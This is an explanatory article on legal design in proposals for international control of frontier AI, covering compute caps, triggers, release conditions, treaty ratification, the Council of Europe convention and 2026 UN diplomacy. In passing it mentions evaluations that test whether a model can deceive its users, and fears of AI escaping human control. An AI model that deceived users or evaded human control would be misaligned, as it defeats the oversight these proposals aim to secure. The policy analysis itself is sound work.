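# Binding and Conditional Measures in Proposals for International Control of Frontier AI

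## What "binding" and "conditional" mean in an agreement on AI

International control of frontier AI would mean that states jointly restrict the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. So far it consists mostly of proposals, which researchers and campaign groups have been drafting since 2023. They worry that people will use such systems to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and that humans will lose control of the systems. The fear of losing control is strongest for superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is.

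Support for the idea grew inside the AI industry in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said development needs to slow down, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

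### Why one country's law would not be enough

Any government could limit its own companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found three reasons to make international agreements as well. First, the supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance will probably take cooperation across borders. Second, the harm from AI would cross borders. Third, competing states may neglect safety to keep up with one another.

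Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody held other countries to the same rule, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, put China's lag at around seven months. Companies are in much the same position as states, because no single laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

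An agreement is hard to reach because of the same rivalry that makes it necessary. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the coordination needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

### Compute, thresholds, evaluations and safety institutes

Four technical terms recur in almost every proposal.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues cite figures of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Regulators like the measure because more compute tends to yield a more capable model, and because chips are physical goods they can count. Researchers disagree about whether the total should include fine-tuning and running the finished model.

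A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which rules apply. The EU's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order had one at 10^26. Proposals for international agreements tend to set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to roughly 10^24 after two years to keep covering the same level of capability. For this reason, the proposals generally provide for regular revision.

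An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can carry out a cyberattack or deceive its users. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the results considerably, and nobody can list in advance every capability that might prove dangerous. The British government's testers have said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

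Those testers work at an *AI safety institute* (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. By early 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up such institutes or similar bodies. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. It and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. An agreement that relied on these institutes would need each country to accept the others' results, since an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own jurisdiction.

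### Legal force and timing

A measure is "binding" when states have a duty to each other under international law to carry it out. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that creates no such duty. Domestic law is separate. The EU's AI Act, for example, binds the companies it covers but gives the EU no legal duty to China.

An agreement can be "binding" even if no one can force the parties to comply. Finke assumes that great powers in an AI agreement could not switch off each other's data centres, and argues that their main reason to comply would then be that a violation would damage their reputation.

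"Conditional" describes when a limit applies. A standing limit applies from the day an agreement takes effect, with no further finding needed, while a conditional limit starts or ends when a particular event happens. This is separate from whether the limit is binding, so a binding limit can be conditional and a non-binding one can apply immediately.

Examples exist for all four combinations. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, drafted an agreement with limits that apply without any further finding. Scholefield and colleagues recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty". Both voluntary examples come from Anthropic. One is a pledge in an essay by Amodei, its chief executive, and the other is a passage in *When AI builds itself*, which the company's in-house institute published in 2026.

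| | Applies at once | Applies on a condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues: no training above 10^24 FLOP | Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues: states pause a model's development if AISIs find its risk unacceptable |
| **Voluntary** | Anthropic's pledge, reported by Huamani and Chan, to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access | Anthropic expects to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably do so |

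Both entries in the binding row are drafts that no state has signed. The voluntary entries are real but loose undertakings. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said the access pledge remains a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until companies settle and publish the details. The other voluntary entry is even looser, because Anthropic wrote that it *expects* it would slow down, which is more a forecast of its own behaviour than a promise.

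How much a measure restricts is separate from whether it is binding or conditional. Amodei ranked possible agreements by how hard they would be to reach. From easiest to hardest, they were a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons, shared testing before release, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a full pause. Governments could write any of these as a treaty or a declaration, and could have it take effect on signature or after some later finding.

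### Triggers, participation conditions and release conditions

A *trigger* is a defined finding or event, such as a failed safety test, that starts a restriction. In TIME in November 2024, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, traced the idea to the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in *Science* that year. These commitments take effect if testers find a forbidden capability in a frontier system.

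A trigger determines when a rule begins to apply. It is easy to confuse with a compute threshold, which determines which training runs the rule covers. A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP, for example, has a threshold but no trigger.

A *participation condition* makes one party's duty depend on what other states do. Treaties commonly contain a mild form of it, so a treaty written to be binding may not yet bind anyone. The Council of Europe's convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap training. It is the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and had 21 signatories in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May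 2026, but the Dutch government's treaty database, in its entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows no date of entry into force beside that ratification.

A participation condition can also apply for as long as a commitment lasts. Anthropic's expected slowdown works this way, because it would continue only if the other leading developers also held back. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read it as a "conditional, collective action" that could not last unless both the United States and China took part.

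A *release condition* is a defined finding or date that loosens or ends a restriction. Finke distinguishes a "relaxation condition", which raises the limit when met, from a "termination condition", which permanently ends the agreement. Many proposals that sound unconditional contain a release condition. For example, a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people and cited by Scher and colleagues, called for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would start without any trigger and last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly backs the project.

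Proposals often combine binding and conditional measures. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argued for a pact with enforceable brakes and shared warning signs that would act as triggers. Wagman also argued that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, which is the reasoning behind participation conditions. Anthropic's institute wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

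### One ban, written five ways

Take a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP, and a company in the United States that plans a run of 3 × 10^25. The clauses below are illustrations and come from no existing draft. As a standing limit, the ban might read:

> No party shall allow a training run above 10^25 FLOP on its territory.

The company cannot start. A developer repeating DeepSeek-R1's training run, at less than half the limit, would notice nothing. Now add a trigger:

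> *Once the parties' AI safety institutes find that frontier models pose an unacceptable risk,* no party shall allow a training run above 10^25 FLOP on its territory.

This time the company goes ahead with training and may finish it unless the institutes make a finding that stops it. If the institutes disagree, or their tests are inconclusive, training continues.

A participation condition attached to the original ban gives a different result:

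> No party shall allow a training run above 10^25 FLOP on its territory, *so long as the United States and China are both parties and both comply.*

Whether the company may train now depends on China as well as the United States. The run is unlawful if China joins and complies, but lawful if China stays out or later cheats. This condition protects each country from being the only one to stop, but it also means that a single breach, or even a believable accusation of one, can release every country from the limits.

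With a release condition, the ban might continue like this:

> No party shall allow a training run above 10^25 FLOP on its territory. *The limit rises to 10^26 FLOP when a council of experts finds that developers can reliably control models of that size.*

The company can start its run only once the council reaches that finding. If the council never does, the limit stays in place. The limit could instead depend on a date, for instance by lapsing after ten years unless the parties renewed it.

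All three conditions fit into one clause:

> *Once the institutes find an unacceptable risk, and so long as the United States and China both comply,* no party shall allow a training run above 10^25 FLOP on its territory, *until the council finds that developers can reliably control larger models.*

All five versions are equally binding because each contains the words "no party shall". Replacing those words with "the parties intend not to" would make all five voluntary without changing their timing.

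A trigger and a release condition differ most when nobody can tell how dangerous a model is. In that case, training can continue under a trigger but stays banned under a release condition. Because evaluations are still immature, such uncertainty is likely, so the choice between the two may matter more than the exact wording of the test.

### When the duty starts

The conditional AI safety treaty belongs in the binding row despite its name. In Barten's first version, the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Scholefield and colleagues kept that structure. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, they wrote, "states parties should ensure its development is paused", with ultimate responsibility for enforcement resting with the states. Although they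 recommended terms rather than drafting treaty articles, a government that ratified such terms and let training continue after a finding would breach international law. Developers above the compute threshold would also face audits from the outset, even without a finding.

Much of the argument between supporters of a ban and supporters of a conditional treaty is therefore about the starting date. Both camps want states to be legally bound, and both regard the United States and China as indispensable. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Scher and colleagues gave three reasons for not waiting. First, the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Second, once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments must control its use as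 well as further training, which requires more invasive measures. Third, chips keep spreading, which makes them harder to track.

On the other side, Barten noted that many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable, and asked whether it was necessary while the technology could still do so much good. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that forecasts for human-level AI range from a few years to a decade, and that a treaty with a trigger handles this uncertainty by restricting development only when the threat gets close, whenever that is.

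That argument holds only if the danger is detected in time. It also loses some of its practical appeal as models improve. In 2024, Barten wrote that all existing AI was far below the danger level and that the treaty would leave it alone. According to Anthropic, the longest software tasks its models could complete grew from about four minutes of human work in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. Task length is a poor proxy for loss of control, but the margin Barten relied on has probably narrowed. As models approach the level at which the institutes would call a halt, less time separates a conditional pause from an immediate one, and more depends on whether a test can catch the danger before the training run ends.

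## Legal form: treaties, framework conventions and voluntary commitments

Supporters of an immediate ban and supporters of a conditional treaty both want limits that bind states, but turning a finished draft into a working legal duty can take years. Researchers disagree about how to handle that delay. Some would accept it to get one precise treaty. Others would settle the easy parts first and leave the hard ones for later, or set aside binding law for now and develop non-binding norms.

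### From draft to legal duty

A treaty goes through five steps: negotiation, signature, ratification, entry into force and implementation in national law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is partway through this process.

Negotiators first agree on a treaty's text, but adopting that text does not place obligations on anyone. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted the text of its treaty on artificial intelligence on 17 May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

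Governments then sign the treaty. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and 16 countries and the EU signed in roughly the first year, according to the journal eucrim. Signing signals support but does not make a state a party. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the rules for making treaties, does place a small duty on states that have signed, which must not defeat the treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify. A government that signed a cap on training and then rushed through an enormous training run before ratifying would arguably break that rule.

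Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, and it usually needs a domestic vote. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, which also binds the country under international law, though a successor can usually drop it more easily. The EU has ratified the AI convention, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The Dutch government's treaty database lists Canada, Israel and Japan as having signed without ratifying.

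The AI convention enters into force, and starts to bind its parties, once it has five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three.

The last step is national law, because treaties bind states but companies do nearly all frontier training. If the United States ratified a cap of 10^25 FLOP, it would be bound to the other parties, but OpenAI would normally not be bound until domestic law imposed the cap on companies. If Congress then refused to pass such a law, the United States would be in breach, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty.

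The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member without ratification, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that this resolution and the Biological Weapons Convention already provide a legal basis for making sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. In principle, states would only have to clarify that both texts cover synthetic DNA, but the paper acknowledges that even this will probably be hard in the current geopolitical climate. A Security Council resolution on frontier AI would avoid the wait for ratification but would still need great-power consent, because the United States and China can each veto it.

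### What a breach costs

A state that breaks a treaty commits a wrong under international law and must stop the breach and repair the damage. Injured states may respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a promised trade concession. They can take the dispute to an international court only if both sides have accepted its authority, and great powers often have not.

A state that breaks a voluntary pledge incurs no legal liability to other states. They can complain or take other measures that were already lawful. Governments have already made such pledges on AI. After the Seoul summit of May 2024, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, welcomed the collaboration there between the United States and China but noted that the commitments "remain voluntary" (*Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*).

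A government's public statements can be legally binding even without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the court concluded that France had meant to be bound. A head of government who solemnly announced a halt to superintelligence development could in theory create a legal duty in the same way. Governments can avoid this by wording such statements as intentions rather than promises.

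Because nobody can force a great power to obey, the gap between breaking a treaty and breaking a pledge is smaller in practice than in law. Treaties can also protect governments from lawsuits, a use that AI proposals seldom mention. Uruguay relied on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty when it defended one of its tobacco controls before a tribunal, and *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls the treaty's role in that case paramount. A government that stopped a foreign company's training run might want the same defence.

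### One detailed treaty

Several groups have drafted treaties that would set limits on frontier AI from the outset. Scholefield and colleagues describe three: a UN "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, a "Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation" by Tolga Bilge, and a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. Each would create an international body to administer the rules.

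The main attraction of a treaty is precision. Bilge's draft would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a government can tell far more easily whether it is complying with a numerical limit than with a principle such as "responsible development". A single text also gives every country the same rule. The biosecurity paper makes this point about DNA synthesis, where sellers in one unregulated country can undo everyone else's screening. A model trained in one country can likewise cause harm in any other.

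The usual objections are that negotiations are expensive, the benefits come late, and the talks may fail or produce an unworkable text, as the tobacco paper warns about treaties in general. The history of arms control suggests that political will matters more than procedure. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union argued about nuclear testing for years, then negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963 and had it in force by October. That treaty was short, though, and did not ban underground tests, partly because the parties could not agree on how to inspect them.

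A precise compute threshold also goes out of date, so Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. If every change needed a new round of ratifications, the treaty would always lag behind. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten controls on chemicals it already covers without fresh ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote binds all of them. An AI treaty could adjust its threshold the same way, if governments were willing to let a vote bind them on a technology so valuable.

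Supporters of a detailed treaty can start with only a few countries. Some proposals suggest that a treaty between two states may be more feasible in the short run, and PauseAI puts the United States and China first and the EU next. Fewer parties have fewer demands to reconcile. But countries outside the treaty could continue developing frontier AI, so a two-party treaty would gain time and would need more members later.

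### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and creates institutions but leaves the detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty with its own signatures and ratifications, so a state can join the framework without joining a protocol.

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas defended a framework convention in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024). As Scholefield and colleagues summarise it, they worry that separate treaties on separate AI problems would fragment the law. A single framework could cover safety, research, standards and the sharing of benefits, with strict rules where governments are willing and the science is firm, and looser rules elsewhere. Villalobos and Maas suggested economic incentives, such as access to markets, to encourage states to join.

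Duncan Cass-Beggs and others published a fuller design the same year, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. It lists nine possible protocols under three aims: sharing AI's benefits, dealing with its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its governance. The design is stricter than the word "framework" suggests, because it would ban development that posed an "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control methods existed.

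The danger is that states join the framework convention but never agree on the specific obligations meant to follow it. Climate change is the standard example. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but the first binding emission targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005. The United States joined the convention but never ratified the protocol. Tobacco control was also slow. The parties to the World Health Organization's framework convention adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, and it came into force in 2018.

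The ozone treaties went much faster. The framework convention of 1985 required no cuts in any chemical, yet the Montreal Protocol followed two years later and was in force by 1989. To guard against the slower pattern, Villalobos and Maas proposed listing the likely protocols in the convention itself, with a timetable for negotiating them, and settling verification and institutions at the start.

That safeguard helps only if governments keep to the timetable. A framework convention suits work that can build up gradually, such as common testing standards or rules for reporting incidents. It works poorly for a cap on training if the danger is only a few years away, unless diplomats negotiate the first protocol alongside the convention. Agreeing on both together would be nearly as hard as agreeing on a single detailed treaty, so the framework would lose most of its advantage in speed.

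### Voluntary norms across many bodies

Other researchers think any new treaty is out of reach for now. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and Huw Roberts and others, in *Global AI Governance* (2024), would strengthen existing arrangements instead. Scholefield and colleagues list the reasons for this view: rivalry between states, differing regulatory approaches in the United States, China and the EU, and what Klein and Patrick call the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying a treaty.

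A "regime complex" is a loose set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. For AI, it includes the UN, the G7, the BRICS group of emerging economies, technical standards bodies, the AI safety institutes and the regular AI summits. It also includes the newer UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) previewed the meeting in July.

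Klein and Patrick expect declarations and shared norms in the short term, with different states joining different bodies, and hope these will make firmer agreements possible later. Roberts and others would add a body of experts to identify common goals and link the institutions, but would give it no formal authority over them. States don't have to ratify such norms, so they can start at once, and a state that would reject a treaty on training may still join a network on testing.

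Voluntary commitments give no assurance that states will change what they do. For example, the World Health Organization's non-binding code on recruiting health workers abroad asks rich countries to avoid draining poorer ones of nurses and doctors. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* found that, four years after the code's adoption, most informants in four high-income countries reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result. Informants had reported much the same after eleven months. This evidence covers only one code and relies on reports from a limited number of people. But the incentives resemble those in AI, because each country that recruits abroad gains from continuing to do so while others hold back.

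Robert Trager and others proposed a way to give non-binding standards some force. An international organisation would certify whether states meet common standards for civilian AI. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. No treaty would have to compel states to join, but those that stayed out would lose trade. The scheme depends on the certified group being large enough for exclusion to do significant harm. If the United States and China both stayed out, neither would suffer much.

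### Which treaties have achieved their aims

All three camps make assumptions about what treaties can do. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to measure the effects of treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

The team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, Hoffman explained in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The team put the results on a common scale, grouped them into six policy fields, and tested whether certain treaty features went with better outcomes.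 *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the protocol published in advance, sets out much of this plan, including comparisons by policy field, enforcement and number of countries involved, which makes it less likely that the team went looking for a striking pattern afterwards.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect in the intended direction, and a few may have done harm. Child labour rose under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest this might be because repressive governments sign for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they fail to comply.

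Treaties outside trade and finance had better results when they included enforcement, which lets a court, committee or other authority impose a specific penalty, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

Two other findings matter for the choice of legal form. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries, perhaps under five, seemed to do better, possibly because large negotiations weaken the text until everyone can accept it. The effects were also largest when researchers measured them from signature, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force, which led the team to suspect that the negotiation itself changes behaviour more than the law does.

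### How far this carries over to AI

No treaty on frontier AI existed to study. The closest of the six fields is security, where the team found no measurable benefit, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy arms control. But the team examined only treaties among more than two countries, so its sample leaves out the agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, including the 1987 treaty under which they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. An AI treaty between the United States and China would be closer to the 1987 treaty than to most of the treaties in the sample.

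Studies may also find no measurable effect because the effect is hard to measure. Security treaties often aim to prevent rare events such as wars, and researchers can hardly count wars that did not happen. With a training cap, they could at least count the runs that exceeded the limit, though not the disasters it prevented.

The result on enforcement also calls for caution, because states may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to an AI treaty would not make a reluctant power comply and might keep it from signing. Still, the finding counts against a treaty that relies on transparency alone, and it gives some support to designs that use trade penalties. AI is unusually suited to trade penalties because advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain.

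The finding on timing gives Klein and Patrick some support, because if most of a treaty's effect comes from negotiation and signature, a declaration might achieve much of the same effect. However, Hoffman's team compared treaties with each other and with the absence of a treaty, so its results cannot show that non-binding agreements work as well, and the code on health workers suggests that they can have very little effect. The finding on size is easier to apply, and it favours a small group of AI powers over a UN negotiation among nearly 200 states, at least for the first agreement.

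### The Council of Europe convention

The one binding AI treaty that governments have concluded covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning, but its Article 3 contains wide exemptions. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption would usually cover frontier training runs, because they take place before release.

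The convention is looser for companies than for public bodies. A party must address the risks from private companies, but it may do so either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking other suitable measures. The EU attached a declaration on this point when it ratified, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign the convention. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported that commentators objected at the time to the text's loopholes and lack of enforcement mechanisms. Judging by Hoffman's evidence, the lack of enforcement is the more serious problem. The convention shows that governments can agree on a binding AI text, but China has not signed it, and governments reached agreement by leaving out the subjects that a frontier AI treaty would cover.

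### Appeals to the United Nations

Pressure for stronger measures grew in September 2026, when Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked governments to agree on international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. A week later, he called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

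*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that warnings from technology executives demand urgent international legal work to regulate AI. Harold Hongju Koh, formerly the US State Department's top lawyer, has helped develop one method that needs no new treaty. During the pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which published statements on how international law already applies to cyber operations against targets such as hospitals and elections, each signed by more than 100 specialists. Koh explained in Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* that the group acted because official efforts had stalled, and that it planned to take up AI as well. Such statements can be issued quickly because no government has to consent, but they can only clarify duties that states already have, and no existing rule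 of international law caps training compute.

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü once led the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, and he and Robinson have both signed a public call for governments to prohibit the most dangerous AI uses and behaviours and to enforce the prohibitions. The nuclear and disease precedents take different legal forms. States had to ratify the main nuclear treaties individually, whereas the World Health Organization's rules on the spread of disease bind every member that does not opt out in time. An opt-out rule would remove much of the delay in an AI agreement, but a state that disliked the limits could still opt out.

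The General Assembly met the following week. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the main events. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. On 22 September, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council.

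The three executives asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Governments could grant all of these requests without a treaty, even though the executives were addressing the one UN body that can bind every member state. Aguirre welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted every country to act at once through its own laws, imposing licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, written by two people who had worked with the UN's AI advisory body, argued that companies should be heard but should not set the terms.

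Trump's position is the largest obstacle to the treaty routes. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under President Biden, but a signature does not commit a later president to seek ratification. Guterres is also stepping down after ten years leading the UN, at a time that *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls critical for global AI governance.

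### Singapore's convention and Britain's compact

*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the Finnish and Norwegian declaration calls for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments. The declaration is a political text and is not binding. Singapore, one of the countries that joined it, went further on 26 September, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". President Erdogan of Turkey also asked for a common legal framework.

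Singapore has not published a draft, and Balakrishnan was suggesting an idea more than making a formal proposal. The speech suggested that the convention would cover rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, ways to intervene when they misbehave, and a meaningful say for states without advanced models. Balakrishnan also said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Such a convention could be legally binding without limiting training. It would also begin in the UN, the kind of large forum where Hoffman's team found the weakest results.

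On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the plan an advantage over the Council of Europe's convention. But the G20 cannot make law and normally produces political declarations, so the compact will probably be voluntary unless governments later write it into a treaty.

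Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A state that ratifies a treaty must change its own law to comply. A voluntary compact would not oblige Parliament to do so, so British developers could wait through the talks and still face no new legal limit at the end.

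## Limits that apply from the first day

Standing limits on AI take two main forms, and most drafts contain both. A cap forbids training above a fixed amount of compute. A ban forbids a kind of system, usually superintelligence, however little compute it takes to build. Compute is only a rough indicator of danger, but inspectors can measure it. There is no agreed way to measure superintelligence, although it is closer to the danger itself.

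### The caps of 2023

In *Taking control* (October 2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil urged governments to limit compute worldwide and to pool safety research in a multinational laboratory. They then drafted the limits as a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), with two thresholds. Developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP, the "Danger Threshold", would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. States would prohibit all systems above 10^24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold", including military ones. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute.

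Besides capping new training, the draft would require states to prohibit anyone from possessing or using a system above the higher threshold. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its later agreement. Read literally, the 2023 draft would have taken GPT-4 out of service. States would also have to run regular tests to prove that they could halt a training run as it reached the threshold or cut off access to a model already on the market.

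Miotti and Wasil drew some of their principles from Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), whose cap of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP is 25 times as high as theirs. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, called for compute thresholds, without naming a figure, and a procedure to lower them as algorithms improved. It also proposed giving countries access to models known to be safe, on the theory that they would then have less reason to race to build their own.

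### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 keeps the figure of 10^24 FLOP and adds rules against the main ways of getting round it. Its limits on training look like this:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
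| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A developer planning a run in the middle band would first hand over all its training code, give supervised access to all its data, and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. If monitoring then revealed worrying abilities, the agreement's technical body could order a pause. This power is a trigger, so even this draft relies partly on tests. It uses them in the middle band, where its authors think the risk is low, and bans runs outright where they doubt that anyone could test in time.

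The separate limit applies to models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models on more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of many of them. No government can recall those copies, but it can stop people from improving them with large amounts of further training. Unlike Miotti and Wasil, Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. The technical body could also grant exceptions, some above the cap, for safety testing, self-driving cars, medicine and other uses it judged safe.

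The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, and a prosecutor could not easily show that a half-finished model would have developed it. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Governments would only have to prove how much compute the developer had used.

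The draft also covers hardware, because a limit on training runs would mean little if people could train models in secret. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to sit in a monitored facility, though its owners could keep it and use it remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory has. At realistic efficiency, someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the banned range, which starts at 10^24 FLOP.

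The limit of 16 partly reflects what governments can find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to locate and one with 10,000 probably is too, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It*, uses the same limit and notes that it is twice what the book called clearly safe.

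### The cap against real models

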